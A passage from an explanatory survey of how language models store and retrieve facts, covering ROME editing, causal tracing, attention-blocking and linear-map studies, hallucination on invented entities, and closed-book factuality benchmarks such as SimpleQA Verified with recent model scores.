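The two-fact memory from the previous section shows what C does. Suppose we want the query k₁ to return (0, 1) instead of (1, 0.6). If we add the difference multiplied by k₁ᵀ, the output for the overlapping key k₂ also changes, from (0.6, 1) to (0, 1.24). If we first multiply k₁ by C⁻¹, we get (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to k₂. The edited memory then returns (0, 1) for k₁ and still returns (0.6, 1) for k₂. A real layer stores far more keys than its vectors have dimensions, so the correction can only reduce the damage to other facts.

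For the test, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each pair a true fact with a false alternative. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The first two columns show how often the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, in the original wording and in paraphrases. The third shows how often the true answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects, whose facts an edit should not change.

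| Method | False answer, original wording | False answer, paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing knowledge neurons achieved little. Fine-tuning changed the target fact but damaged neighbouring facts. ROME largely avoided both problems. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote about his work with "a fellow physician". It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, a mistake it had made before the edit.

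ROME's edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, which matched the tracing results. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found where and how the model stores facts. The edits worked in only one direction, so changing a model's answers about the Space Needle didn't change its answers about Seattle's landmarks.

### Blocking attention

Causal tracing finds hidden states that carry a fact, but it doesn't show when the information moves from the subject to the end of the prompt. To study this movement, Geva, Bastings and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, using only prompts that the model completed correctly. They blocked the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens across several consecutive layers.

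Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 per cent. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject.

The researchers also converted the subject's hidden states into tokens, using the matrix that a model normally applies after its last layer. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The last two look like cross-talk from a similar country, although this method is approximate.

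In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the updates from early MLP layers reduced that share by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30 per cent. This supports the view that MLP layers look up the subject's attributes.

Attention extracted the answer more often than the MLP layers did. In 68.2 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention update to the last token had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP updates. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens read from the subject's hidden state, so attention was doing more than copying the most prominent attribute.

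Some facts seem to be stored partly in the attention weights. In 30 per cent of GPT-2's extractions and 39 per cent of GPT-J's, an attention head's own weights linked a token of the subject to the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that factual associations in Qwen-based models were more concentrated in attention than in MLP modules. It also confirmed that early MLP layers are important in GPT-based models.

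### Athletes and their sports

These experiments show where the lookup happens, but not how the weights perform it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain one narrow case neuron by neuron. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open model, and 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. To limit lucky guesses, they kept only athletes for whom the model assigned the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent.

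They first stripped the model down to the parts the task needed. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the surname's token, MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the athlete, and an attention head in layer 16 reads out the sport. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a fixed linear readout taken from that head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 per cent. They also removed the words before the name and all attention from layer 2 onwards. Accuracy was then 85 per cent if the lookup stopped at layer 6, and up to 94 per cent with more MLP layers. The model therefore looks up an athlete's sport when it processes the name, even if nothing in the prompt has mentioned sport.

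The remaining part of the model is a stack of five MLP layers that turns a name into a sport. For two-token names, the input to this stack is close to the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. The inputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball, therefore add up to about the same total as those for the invented names "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". A linear readout that gives high basketball scores to both real players must also give a high score to at least one of the invented names. Michael Jordan's vector also starts out close to that of every other Michael, whatever sport they play. The MLP layers have to change these distances before closeness can be used to identify an athlete's sport.

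The Google DeepMind team found evidence against the simpler of two explanations it tested, in which each neuron recognises certain full names and directly adds everything the model knows about those people. If that were right, all five MLP layers could work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them hurt performance, so later layers were building on earlier ones. The same neurons would also matter for every fact about a person, but when the team tested nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact generally didn't matter for another. The only moderate correlation was between the year of his NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympic appearances.

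The other explanation was that the first few layers scramble each name into a vector nearly perpendicular to all others, like the keys of a good associative memory, and later layers look up the scrambled version. If the early layers only scrambled names, a simple classifier shouldn't be able to read the sport from their output. But classifiers were about 50 per cent accurate from the start, compared with 33 per cent by chance, and improved fairly smoothly across layers, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, which pure scrambling wouldn't produce. The early layers did break up much of the additive structure, so a weaker version of the idea could still be right, but the team found it very hard to test.

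One neuron in layer 5 was easier to interpret. A random baseball player activated it more strongly than a random other athlete 89% of the time (an AUROC of 0.89). But it also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links" headings. The team said they had mostly failed to explain how the five layers work. Their results show that Pythia does something like a table lookup, but not which keys it compares or whether it chooses the nearest one.

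### Adding up partial answers

The readout is easier to analyse. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied it in the same model with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each attention head and MLP layer directly raised or lowered the score of each possible answer, and whether each head's contribution came from the subject or the relation.

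Some heads relied mainly on the subject and raised the scores of tokens linked to the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others relied mainly on the relation and raised the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, largely regardless of the subject. A third group used both. MLP layers at the last token also raised the scores of many countries without favouring the correct one. "Italy" scored highest because both the subject and the relation contributed to its score.

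Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a rule for testing whether a number is divisible by six. The rule gives "true" one point if the number is divisible by two and another if it is divisible by three, and it always gives "false" 1.5 points. "True" therefore wins only when the number passes both tests. Nichani and colleagues' constructed attention memory picked out "Paris" in much the same way.

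The heads that read the subject are imprecise. One of them raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asked for his country. This helps explain why other facts about the subject often appear among a model's top tokens, alongside wrong answers of the right type. The evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of facts, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the top ten tokens. The relation heads in larger models also showed signs of depending more on the subject.

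### Where tracing and editing disagree

Meng and colleagues treated successful editing as confirmation of their tracing results. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the two agree for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to edit each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better in layers where that fact has a strong tracing effect.

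Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had the largest effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. Many facts seemed to be concentrated in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits in layers 4 to 9 still changed them successfully.

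One reason for caution is that ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer after noise was added to the subject. Even on the last task, which closely resembles causal tracing, tracing explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

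Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing finds where information about a fact is present as the model runs, while editing finds where a change can override it. The hidden state is a running sum, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. ROME's success therefore shows that an MLP layer can act as an associative memory for a new fact, but not that training put the original fact in that layer.

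### More than one route through the layers

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg questioned whether fact retrieval happens in any single place in a model. They studied LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts with one-token answers that the model got right.

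For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first looked for the layer after which the subject needs no further processing. They copied the hidden states at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into every later layer, so that those layers could not change them. On average, the models could still give the correct answer ("German" in this example) when the copied states came from layer 4.6 or later in LLaMA and layer 8.0 or later in Qwen. This agrees with the earlier finding that models look up the subject in early to middle layers.

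They then searched for a minimal path, a set of layers from which none can be removed without losing the answer. They passed Merkel's hidden states through only the chosen layers. Between those layers, they inserted states from the same prompt with Merkel replaced by Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary for the answer.

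| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main path, counting the input vectors as one step | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Retrieval almost always took several layers, which contradicts the idea that a single layer looks up the fact. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than LLaMA, since two thirds of LLaMA's main paths used every layer up to the end of the path. In "distributed" retrieval, a layer can be essential because it holds part of the fact or because it converts the hidden state into a form that the next layer can use. Hochman and colleagues allow for both possibilities, but their method doesn't distinguish between them.

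The researchers also tested whether the path ends in one complete record of the subject. They gave the later layers the final hidden state but replaced everything before it with the states for Gates. LLaMA then failed on 44.5 per cent of prompts and Qwen on 56 per cent. In those cases, one finished vector wasn't enough to produce the answer, because later tokens also needed information from earlier stages of the lookup.

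Hochman and colleagues found the alternative paths by continuing the search past the layer where the main path ended. For about a third of prompts, they could also join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. There may be many more routes, since the search tried only some combinations of layers. However, these routes appear under intervention, and the researchers don't know whether a model uses them without it. When they stopped inserting the states for Gates, the alternative paths ended even later, at about layer 18 in LLaMA and 21 in Qwen, so the evidence that spare routes exist is stronger than the evidence for their location.

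Redundancy could explain the puzzle Hase and colleagues found. If the subject's hidden state must pass through several stages, an edit at any essential stage could change the answer, wherever the original fact is stored.

### What remains of a single lookup

The best-supported part of the lookup account is that models use the subject of a question to look up facts about it. In models from GPT-2 to Qwen3, early and middle layers turn a name into a hidden state from which later layers can extract facts. MLP layers perform much of this conversion in most of the models studied. Researchers can also write a new fact into an MLP layer as a key and a value, and the model will then use it to answer paraphrased prompts. But they haven't found a single layer that holds a given fact, or shown that the layers select the nearest stored key.

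The evidence also suggests that the model doesn't use a single query for "Georges Bizet, year of birth". When the name comes first, the model looks up Bizet before it has processed the question, and later combines the results with information about the relation. This makes distance a less reliable sign that a fact is missing. A hidden state at "Bizet" could be close to a stored centre because the model has stored a lot about his operas, even if it never learned his birth year. At the end of the prompt, heads that respond mainly to the relation may raise the scores of plausible years whether or not the model has stored anything about the composer.

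The invented entities used by Liang and colleagues largely avoided this problem. Each had only one fact, its code, so a model that recognised the entity had also stored its fact. A model can recognise a real person without having stored the particular fact a question asks for.

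## Answers computed from structure that facts share

A model may be able to answer a question about a person without having stored the answer, because many facts follow patterns. Most people who live in Paris speak French, for example, so a model that knows where someone lives can make a good guess at their language. A model might therefore compute answers from patterns that many facts share, instead of looking them up in a table of separate facts. Such a model could also produce answers about people who don't exist.

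### One map for many subjects

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one simple formula could stand in for a model's later layers across a whole relation, such as "plays the instrument". The formula is

o = Ws + b

Here s is the hidden state at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and o approximates the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts its answer. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject, so if the formula works, Miles Davis leads to "trumpet" and Cat Stevens to "guitar" only because their hidden states differ. The formula is an affine map, and Hernandez and colleagues call this use of it a linear relational embedding.

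They calculated the map from eight example subjects instead of training it. For each subject, they calculated how small changes in s would change o, then averaged the results to get W. They then scaled W up by a constant because the average understated the size of the changes.

The researchers tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. For 48 per cent of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the model for most subjects. It did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched its answers more than 6 per cent of the time.

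Hernandez and colleagues also used an approximate inverse of W to calculate how to change Miles Davis's hidden state so that the model would answer "guitar". For selected relations, such edits worked about as well as inserting another subject's whole hidden state. This is evidence that the model uses the directions in s that the map finds.

The map can recover an answer that the model fails to give. If a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J usually repeats "Oslo" in a third sentence. Across 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model's top answer was correct 2 per cent of the time. When the researchers applied the map to the last mention of the subject, its top answer was correct 54 per cent of the time.

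### What the early layers contribute

A simple readout doesn't explain how the facts got into s. When Hernandez and colleagues applied the same kind of map to the subject's input vector, before the early layers had processed it, the map matched the model much less often. The early layers' processing is therefore essential, and it could include looking up facts.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) examines why the linear map works better for some relations than others. In OLMo-3-7B, the map matched the model's answers 87.5 per cent of the time for capital cities and 7.5 per cent for people's fathers. The researchers placed each subject in the neutral prompt "… is known for" and used its hidden state to rank candidate output tokens. The map worked better for relations where the model's answers ranked higher. The rank correlation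 was 0.74 across 28 relations, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. The map seems to work when the answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state.

They also tested what each term of the maps contributes, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The intact capital-city map gave the correct capital for 12 of them. Combining its b with the subject term, Ws, from the largest-city map also gave 12 correct capitals, while b alone gave none. So b mostly determines the relation, and Ws supplies the information about the subject.

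Both studies score only the first token of an answer, which can overstate the map's accuracy. When Rohweder and colleagues asked which university people had attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match that token without any information about the person.

Rohweder and colleagues argue that lookup and shared structure are compatible, because a simple map could select from the attributes that earlier layers have looked up.

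### Storing facts in the subject's vector

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) worked out how a model could store facts so that a simple selection step can retrieve them. They consider N subjects and R relations. Each relation pairs every subject with a different answer at random, so the facts have no pattern to exploit.

Their Theorem 4.1 shows that a one-layer transformer can answer every single-hop question if its vectors have 6R log N + 1 numbers and its MLP width is proportional to R log N. Squaring the number of subjects, N, roughly doubles the length of the vectors.

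The proof puts the answers into the subject's vector. Miles Davis's vector would have one block of numbers for "trumpet" and another for Alton, his birthplace. The MLP keeps the block that answers the question and sets the others to zero. Suppose every number x in a block is 0 or 1, and the relation supplies a signal g that is 1 for the block to keep and 0 for the rest. The MLP calculates x + g − 1 and replaces negative results with zero, which gives x in the block to keep and 0 everywhere else. The same rule works for every subject, so the MLP doesn't have to store any facts.

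Separate blocks simplify the proof, but a trained model can also add the codes for all the answers together. The resulting vector is a superposition, and a different linear map extracts each answer from it.

This design doesn't reduce total storage. The model needs a vector for each of the N subjects, so its embedding table, which holds the input vector for every token, contains about 6NR log N numbers. A counting argument by Dugan and colleagues rules out any reduction, because random facts need the same minimum number of bits wherever the model stores them. The design does reduce computation, because the model reads only one row of the table for each token but multiplies by the whole of an MLP matrix.

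Fetching a row is also a lookup, but it uses the token's number and doesn't compare distances. Real names usually take several tokens, so there is no single row for "Miles Davis". Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that in real models the superposition may form in intermediate layers instead. Earlier layers would then have to assemble Davis's attributes from the pieces of his name, and they could still do this by matching keys.

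### What training finds

To see whether training produces this design, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With vectors of 128 numbers, the models learned all the facts for up to 16 relations. When the researchers froze the subject vectors at random values, so that the other weights had to store the facts, the models needed vectors of 512 numbers to learn the facts for 16 relations.

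They then kept the number of relations at eight and varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768. The required vector length grew with log N when the vectors were trainable, as the theorem predicts. When the vectors were frozen, it grew roughly in proportion to N if the MLP's width was fixed, and to √N if the MLP widened along with the vectors.

In the most direct test of the mechanism, Ravfogel and colleagues kept a trained MLP and changed all the facts. They drew new random answers for every subject and used linear maps fitted to the original model to calculate subject vectors encoding those answers. Without retraining, the MLP correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. The same procedure gave results close to chance in the models with random subject vectors. The original model's MLP had learned to select an answer from whatever the subject vector contained.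 The Hazy Research group instead changed a model's facts by replacing its MLP. Small transformers can therefore store facts in either the subject vectors or the MLP, depending on how researchers train them.

The two kinds of model also made different errors. With vectors of only 48 numbers, too few to hold all the facts, a model with trained vectors was right 59 per cent of the time. In 84 per cent of its errors, it gave the answer to another question about the same subject, compared with 39 per cent for a frozen-vector model with similar accuracy. Only about 3 per cent of the trained-vector model's errors were answers belonging to a subject with a similar vector. All relations in these experiments drew their answers from the same pool, which makes them easier to confuse than relations with different kinds of answer, such as a birth year and a city.

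The tests on pretrained models are preliminary. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear maps from subjects' hidden states to the output vectors of the correct answers. On facts from Wikipedia that three models knew, the maps ranked the right token first 53 to 55 per cent of the time, against 14 to 18 per cent for always choosing the most common answer. The maps worked best on hidden states from about three quarters of the way through the layers. Because the researchers trained the maps to find the answers, the result shows that the information is present in linear form, but not that the models use it.

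### Chains of facts

A single vector cannot store the answers to all the questions that chain several facts about a subject, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", because there are too many possible chains. With R relations and *k* hops, a subject has R*ᵏ* of them, which is 65,536 for 16 relations and four hops.

Ravfogel and colleagues describe two ways a transformer with *k* layers can answer such questions without a reasoning trace. In one, the vectors stay short, but the MLP needs a width proportional to NR because it looks up the next subject at every hop. In the other, each vector holds the answers to all the chains in advance, so its length grows as R*ᵏ* log N.

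They also prove a lower bound on the storage needed (Theorem 4.2). If a subject's vector is too small for even its own R facts, the attention and MLP weights must hold at least on the order of N log N bits. The bound disappears only when the vector has room for about R*ᵏ* answers. Between these extremes, the proof shows that the weights need at least about N/R*ᵏ* bits, but they expect the true requirement to be higher.

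A reasoning trace removes this requirement (Theorem 4.4). Once the model has written the name of x's wife, it can fetch her vector and look up her mother there, as if answering a new single-hop question. One layer is then enough, with vectors whose length is proportional to R log N + *k*. In experiments with 2,048 subjects, models trained to write every intermediate answer were almost always right, even with four hops and 16 relations. Without the trace, accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops and relations increased. The theorems give no such advantage for single-hop questions, which need only one selection.

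### Closeness without a stored link

A model must store every answer when facts are random, but when facts form a connected pattern, it can sometimes skip the intermediate steps. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, using a graph of made-up entities in which many separate paths branch out from one starting point. They trained transformers to memorise each link between neighbouring entities and, using 75 per cent of the paths, to name the first entity on a path when given the last.

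On graphs of up to 50,000 entities, the models named the first entity on the remaining paths with up to 100 per cent accuracy. They had placed the first and last entities of each path close together, so they could find the answer in a single comparison. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory. If a model had stored each link separately, it would have had to chain up to ten lookups, with no training feedback on the steps in between.

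The arrangement also appeared in models trained only on the links, and the obvious explanations don't account for it. On small graphs, the same architectures could store each link separately when the researchers froze the entities' vectors. Separate storage also formed within two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. The geometric arrangement saved little or no space, since separate storage takes at most twice as much for graphs like these. Researchers don't yet know why training favours the geometric arrangement.

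These are symbolic tasks, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that a lookup is enough to explain how models handle facts that don't depend on one another. But their result is a problem for using closeness as proof of knowledge, because the entities at either end of a path were close together even though no training example had linked them directly. The implied connection was real in this case, but a model could infer a false one in the same way.

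### A plausible answer for anyone

An affine map Ws + b returns an output for any vector s, even one for an invented person. Suppose the map outputs scores for three tokens, "trumpet", "guitar" and "Paris", and that b is (2, 2, 0) for the relation "plays the instrument". For Miles Davis, Ws adds (3, 0, 0), and softmax gives "trumpet" a probability of 95 per cent. For an invented name, Ws might add only (0.2, 0, 0). "Trumpet" then gets 52 per cent and "guitar" 42 per cent, so the model is still very likely to name an instrument. The near-tie is a sign of uncertainty here, but the scores would not be close if b strongly favoured one instrument.

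In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make up answers more often for relations that an affine map fits well. Their benchmark, SyntHal, has 15 relations with 200 invented subjects each. Its questions include which country Tedoso Hall is in and who runs Dalete Systems. The model should decline to answer, and any specific answer counts as a hallucination. A check against Wikipedia and Wikidata found no possible real match for 2,995 of the 3,000 prompts.

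To measure linearity on real facts, the researchers fitted an affine map for each relation and calculated how much closer in direction it brought the hidden states of new subjects to those of their answers. The relation between a landmark and its country scored 0.94, and the relation between a company and its chief executive scored 0.62. The table shows how often each model answered instead of declining, averaged over relations, and how strongly its hallucination rate correlated with linearity.

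| Model | Told to answer in a short phrase | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure of the answer | Correlation with linearity (short-phrase prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-IT | 63.5% | 0% | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.5% | 0.03% | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48.0% | 3.9% | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.1% | 0% | 0.60 |

The models answered more often for more linear relations. Among 13,960 wrong answers about real subjects, those for more linear relations were more often of the right type, such as a real country. For less linear relations, the models more often invented a name, such as "Salomon Menuhin" for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin.

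Lu and colleagues checked several other explanations for the correlation on invented subjects. The correlation held when they controlled separately for prompt length and for how much the invented names sounded like real ones. A more serious alternative explanation is the number of possible answers. A relation such as "on which continent" has few, which could make it both easier to fit with a linear map and more likely to prompt a guess. Linearity remained a significant predictor under five of six controls for the range and spread of answers. It was no longer significant (p = 0.09) under the sixth, which used the effective number of answers, a count that gives rare answers less weight.

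The estimates are also imprecise, because there were only 15 relations per model. For Gemma, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.95. The researchers never applied their fitted maps to the invented subjects or altered the models' hidden states, so the study doesn't show that a shared map produced the answers.

The effect of the instructions matters more in practice. Telling the models to admit ignorance almost eliminated hallucinations on SyntHal, so a model can withhold a plausible answer even when it has one available. But SyntHal contains only invented subjects, so it can't show how many correct answers the same instruction would suppress.

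### From Paris to French, and from Paris to Java

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same mechanism produces both useful inferences and false ones. In their example, a model trained on facts about other people learns that those who live in Paris speak French. When it learns that Raul lives in Paris, it infers that he speaks French. If the other Paris residents in the training data code in Java instead, it infers that Raul codes in Java. They call this out-of-context reasoning because the model combines facts from its training that the prompt doesn't mention.

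Researchers fine-tuned five models of seven to nine billion parameters on facts about invented people. For a fifth of the people, the training text gave two linked facts, such as city and language. For the rest it gave only one, and the researchers tested whether the model ranked the matching second fact highly. The best rank is 0, and random guessing among the five possible answers would average 2.

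For real links between cities and languages, the average ranks were between 0 and 0.13. For made-up links, such as between professions and colours, 17 of the 20 results were better than 2, though a few were only slightly better. Qwen-2-7B did much worse than guessing on two made-up links. Real links have an advantage because they agree with what the model had already learned. Even so, four examples of each link could be enough for a model to extend a made-up link to new people.

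Huang and colleagues trace this behaviour to how attention layers store their weights. An attention head multiplies a token's vector by two matrices in turn, called the value and output matrices. Replacing them with a single combined matrix changes what the head learns, even though the head can still compute the same things. In a one-layer model, both versions learned the training facts perfectly, but only the one with two matrices inferred the missing facts.

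A small matrix illustrates why. Its rows stand for Alice and Raul, and its columns for "lives in Paris" and "speaks French". Alice's row is (1, 1) and Raul's is (1, x), where x is the fact missing from the training data. Training a single combined matrix favours a small Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is 1.73 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, so x stays at 0. Training two separate matrices favours a small nuclear norm for their product, which is the sum of its singular values (the amounts by which it stretches vectors along its main directions). This sum is 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so the model fills in "speaks French" for Raul.

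The calculation doesn't depend on what the columns mean, so "codes in Java" would give the same result. In their full analysis, Huang and colleagues prove that the inferred answer outscores every alternative by at least √(m/n) or 1, whichever is smaller. Here m is the number of people with both facts in the training data and n is the number with only one. For facts in the training data, the margin is at least 1. When only a fifth of people have both facts, the margin for the inferred answer is at least 0.5. The proof covers a one-layer model with fixed attention. Large transformers do keep the two matrices separate, but this has not been proven to explain their behaviour.

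### How the predictions differ

If a model retrieves facts by nearest-neighbour lookup, it should give an invented composer the birth year of the stored composer whose key is closest. If it uses a shared map, it should give a date typical of composers, and it should answer more often for some relations than for others. SyntHal fits the second prediction, but a matrix memory could produce a similar pattern if many stored facts share the same few answers. Other errors more closely resemble lookup. Rohweder and colleagues examined OLMo's hidden state for the actor Barry Sobel and found "Jewish" and "Israel" among the top tokens, which they attribute to the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel.

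Editing should also have different side effects when facts share structure. In a table of well-separated facts, changing one entry doesn't change the others, and ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, came fairly close to this. If facts share a geometry, moving one entity can disturb others. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports that editing facts in a model trained on a structured graph distorted the arrangement of its entities and sometimes destroyed it. It also reports similar damage to the arrangement of the days of the week in pretrained Llama and Mamba models. But shared structure doesn't make every edit harmful. In the random-fact models of Ravfogel and colleagues, changing one answer in a subject's vector left the subject's other answers largely intact. The risk seems to be greatest when the facts depend on one another, as in the order of the weekdays.

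The accounts differ over which part of a model has to grow as it stores more facts. If separate facts are stored under fixed random keys, the attention or MLP weights must grow in proportion to the number of facts. If the subject vectors are learned, those weights can grow with log N, while the embedding table takes up the rest. The total for random facts is about the same either way, so we can't tell from a model's size which method it uses. Real facts have regularities that could reduce the total, but Ravfogel and colleagues deliberately removed these from their experiments, so their results don't show how much storage a real model saves.

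## What single-hop questions measure

If a model correctly answers that a man from Paris speaks French, it may have stored that fact about him or inferred it from the city. A benchmark of factual memory scores only the answer, so its designers try to isolate memory by turning off search, leaving documents out of the prompt, and choosing questions that a model is unlikely to get right unless it has stored the fact.

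### Closed-book benchmarks

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question must have a single answer that won't change over time. One person wrote the question and its answer, another answered it independently, and the researchers dropped it if the two answers disagreed. To make the set hard, they kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong.

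Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The summary score, called the F-score, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model got right and the share of its attempts that were right. For C correct answers, A attempts and N questions, this works out as

F = 2C / (N + A)

In 2024, GPT-4o attempted 99 per cent of the questions and got 38.2 per cent of them right, for an F-score of 38.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted only 65 per cent and got 28.9 per cent of all the questions right, but its F-score was 35.0 because it made fewer mistakes. The F-score still rewards guessing. An extra attempt raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, so a model with a score of 40 per cent gains from any guess with a better than one-in-five chance.

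Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. The original included 119 questions about when different Colombian municipalities were founded, which gave an advantage to any model that knew a lot about Colombia. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and types of answer, and corrected or dropped questions whose sources conflicted. Among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Because of this selection, the score is more useful for comparing models than for estimating what share of all facts of this kind a model knows.

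*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) describes a more mechanical way to write questions. Its benchmark, EntityQuestions, takes 24 relations, such as place of birth, from Wikidata, an open database of facts. Handwritten templates turn each subject, relation and object into a question. The benchmark was built to test systems that search for documents, but its questions also work without documents. Each question corresponds to a single database entry, so nobody has to judge how many facts are needed to answer it.

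### Recent scores

The April 2026 technical report for V4, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, contains some of the newest published results for SimpleQA Verified. Both *DeepSeek V4*, a page of notes on the report, and the news site ForkLog reproduce the figures. Google DeepMind (2025) published a score for Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025. The table compares these results with some earlier ones from Haas and colleagues.

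| Model | Published | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | September 2025 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | September 2025 | 19.2% |

Haas and colleagues ran their tests without search. They found that models with search get nearly every question right, so the scores in DeepSeek's comparison suggest that the models compared there didn't use search either.

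Newer models have results on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test that penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs it, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with 44 on a scale from −100 to 100. This score can't be compared with the percentages in the table.

GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5 had the year before. We can't tell from the percentage of correct answers whether GPT-5.4 stored fewer of these facts or declined to answer more often.

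### Willingness to answer

Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, while GPT-5 attempted 94.6 per cent. Opus 4 was right on 54.1 per cent of the questions it attempted, and GPT-5 on 53.8 per cent. Opus 4 probably tended to decline questions it would have got wrong, so these similar rates don't show that the two models stored equally many facts. But Opus 4's score of 19.2 per cent correct across all questions is likely to understate what it could have recalled.

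Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Epoch AI, a research group, runs its own version of the benchmark. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, when the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. It chose the wording after trying nine instructions on 12 models. Among the models it tested again, the average share of declined questions fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent, and it withdrew its older scores.

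The new instruction makes models easier to compare, but it also makes them guess more, and some of those guesses will be right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined less often than Mythos 5 on AA-Omniscience without search, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its score after subtracting errors was about the same, but it would have appeared to have the better memory on a test that counts only correct answers.

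### Faulty and outdated answer keys

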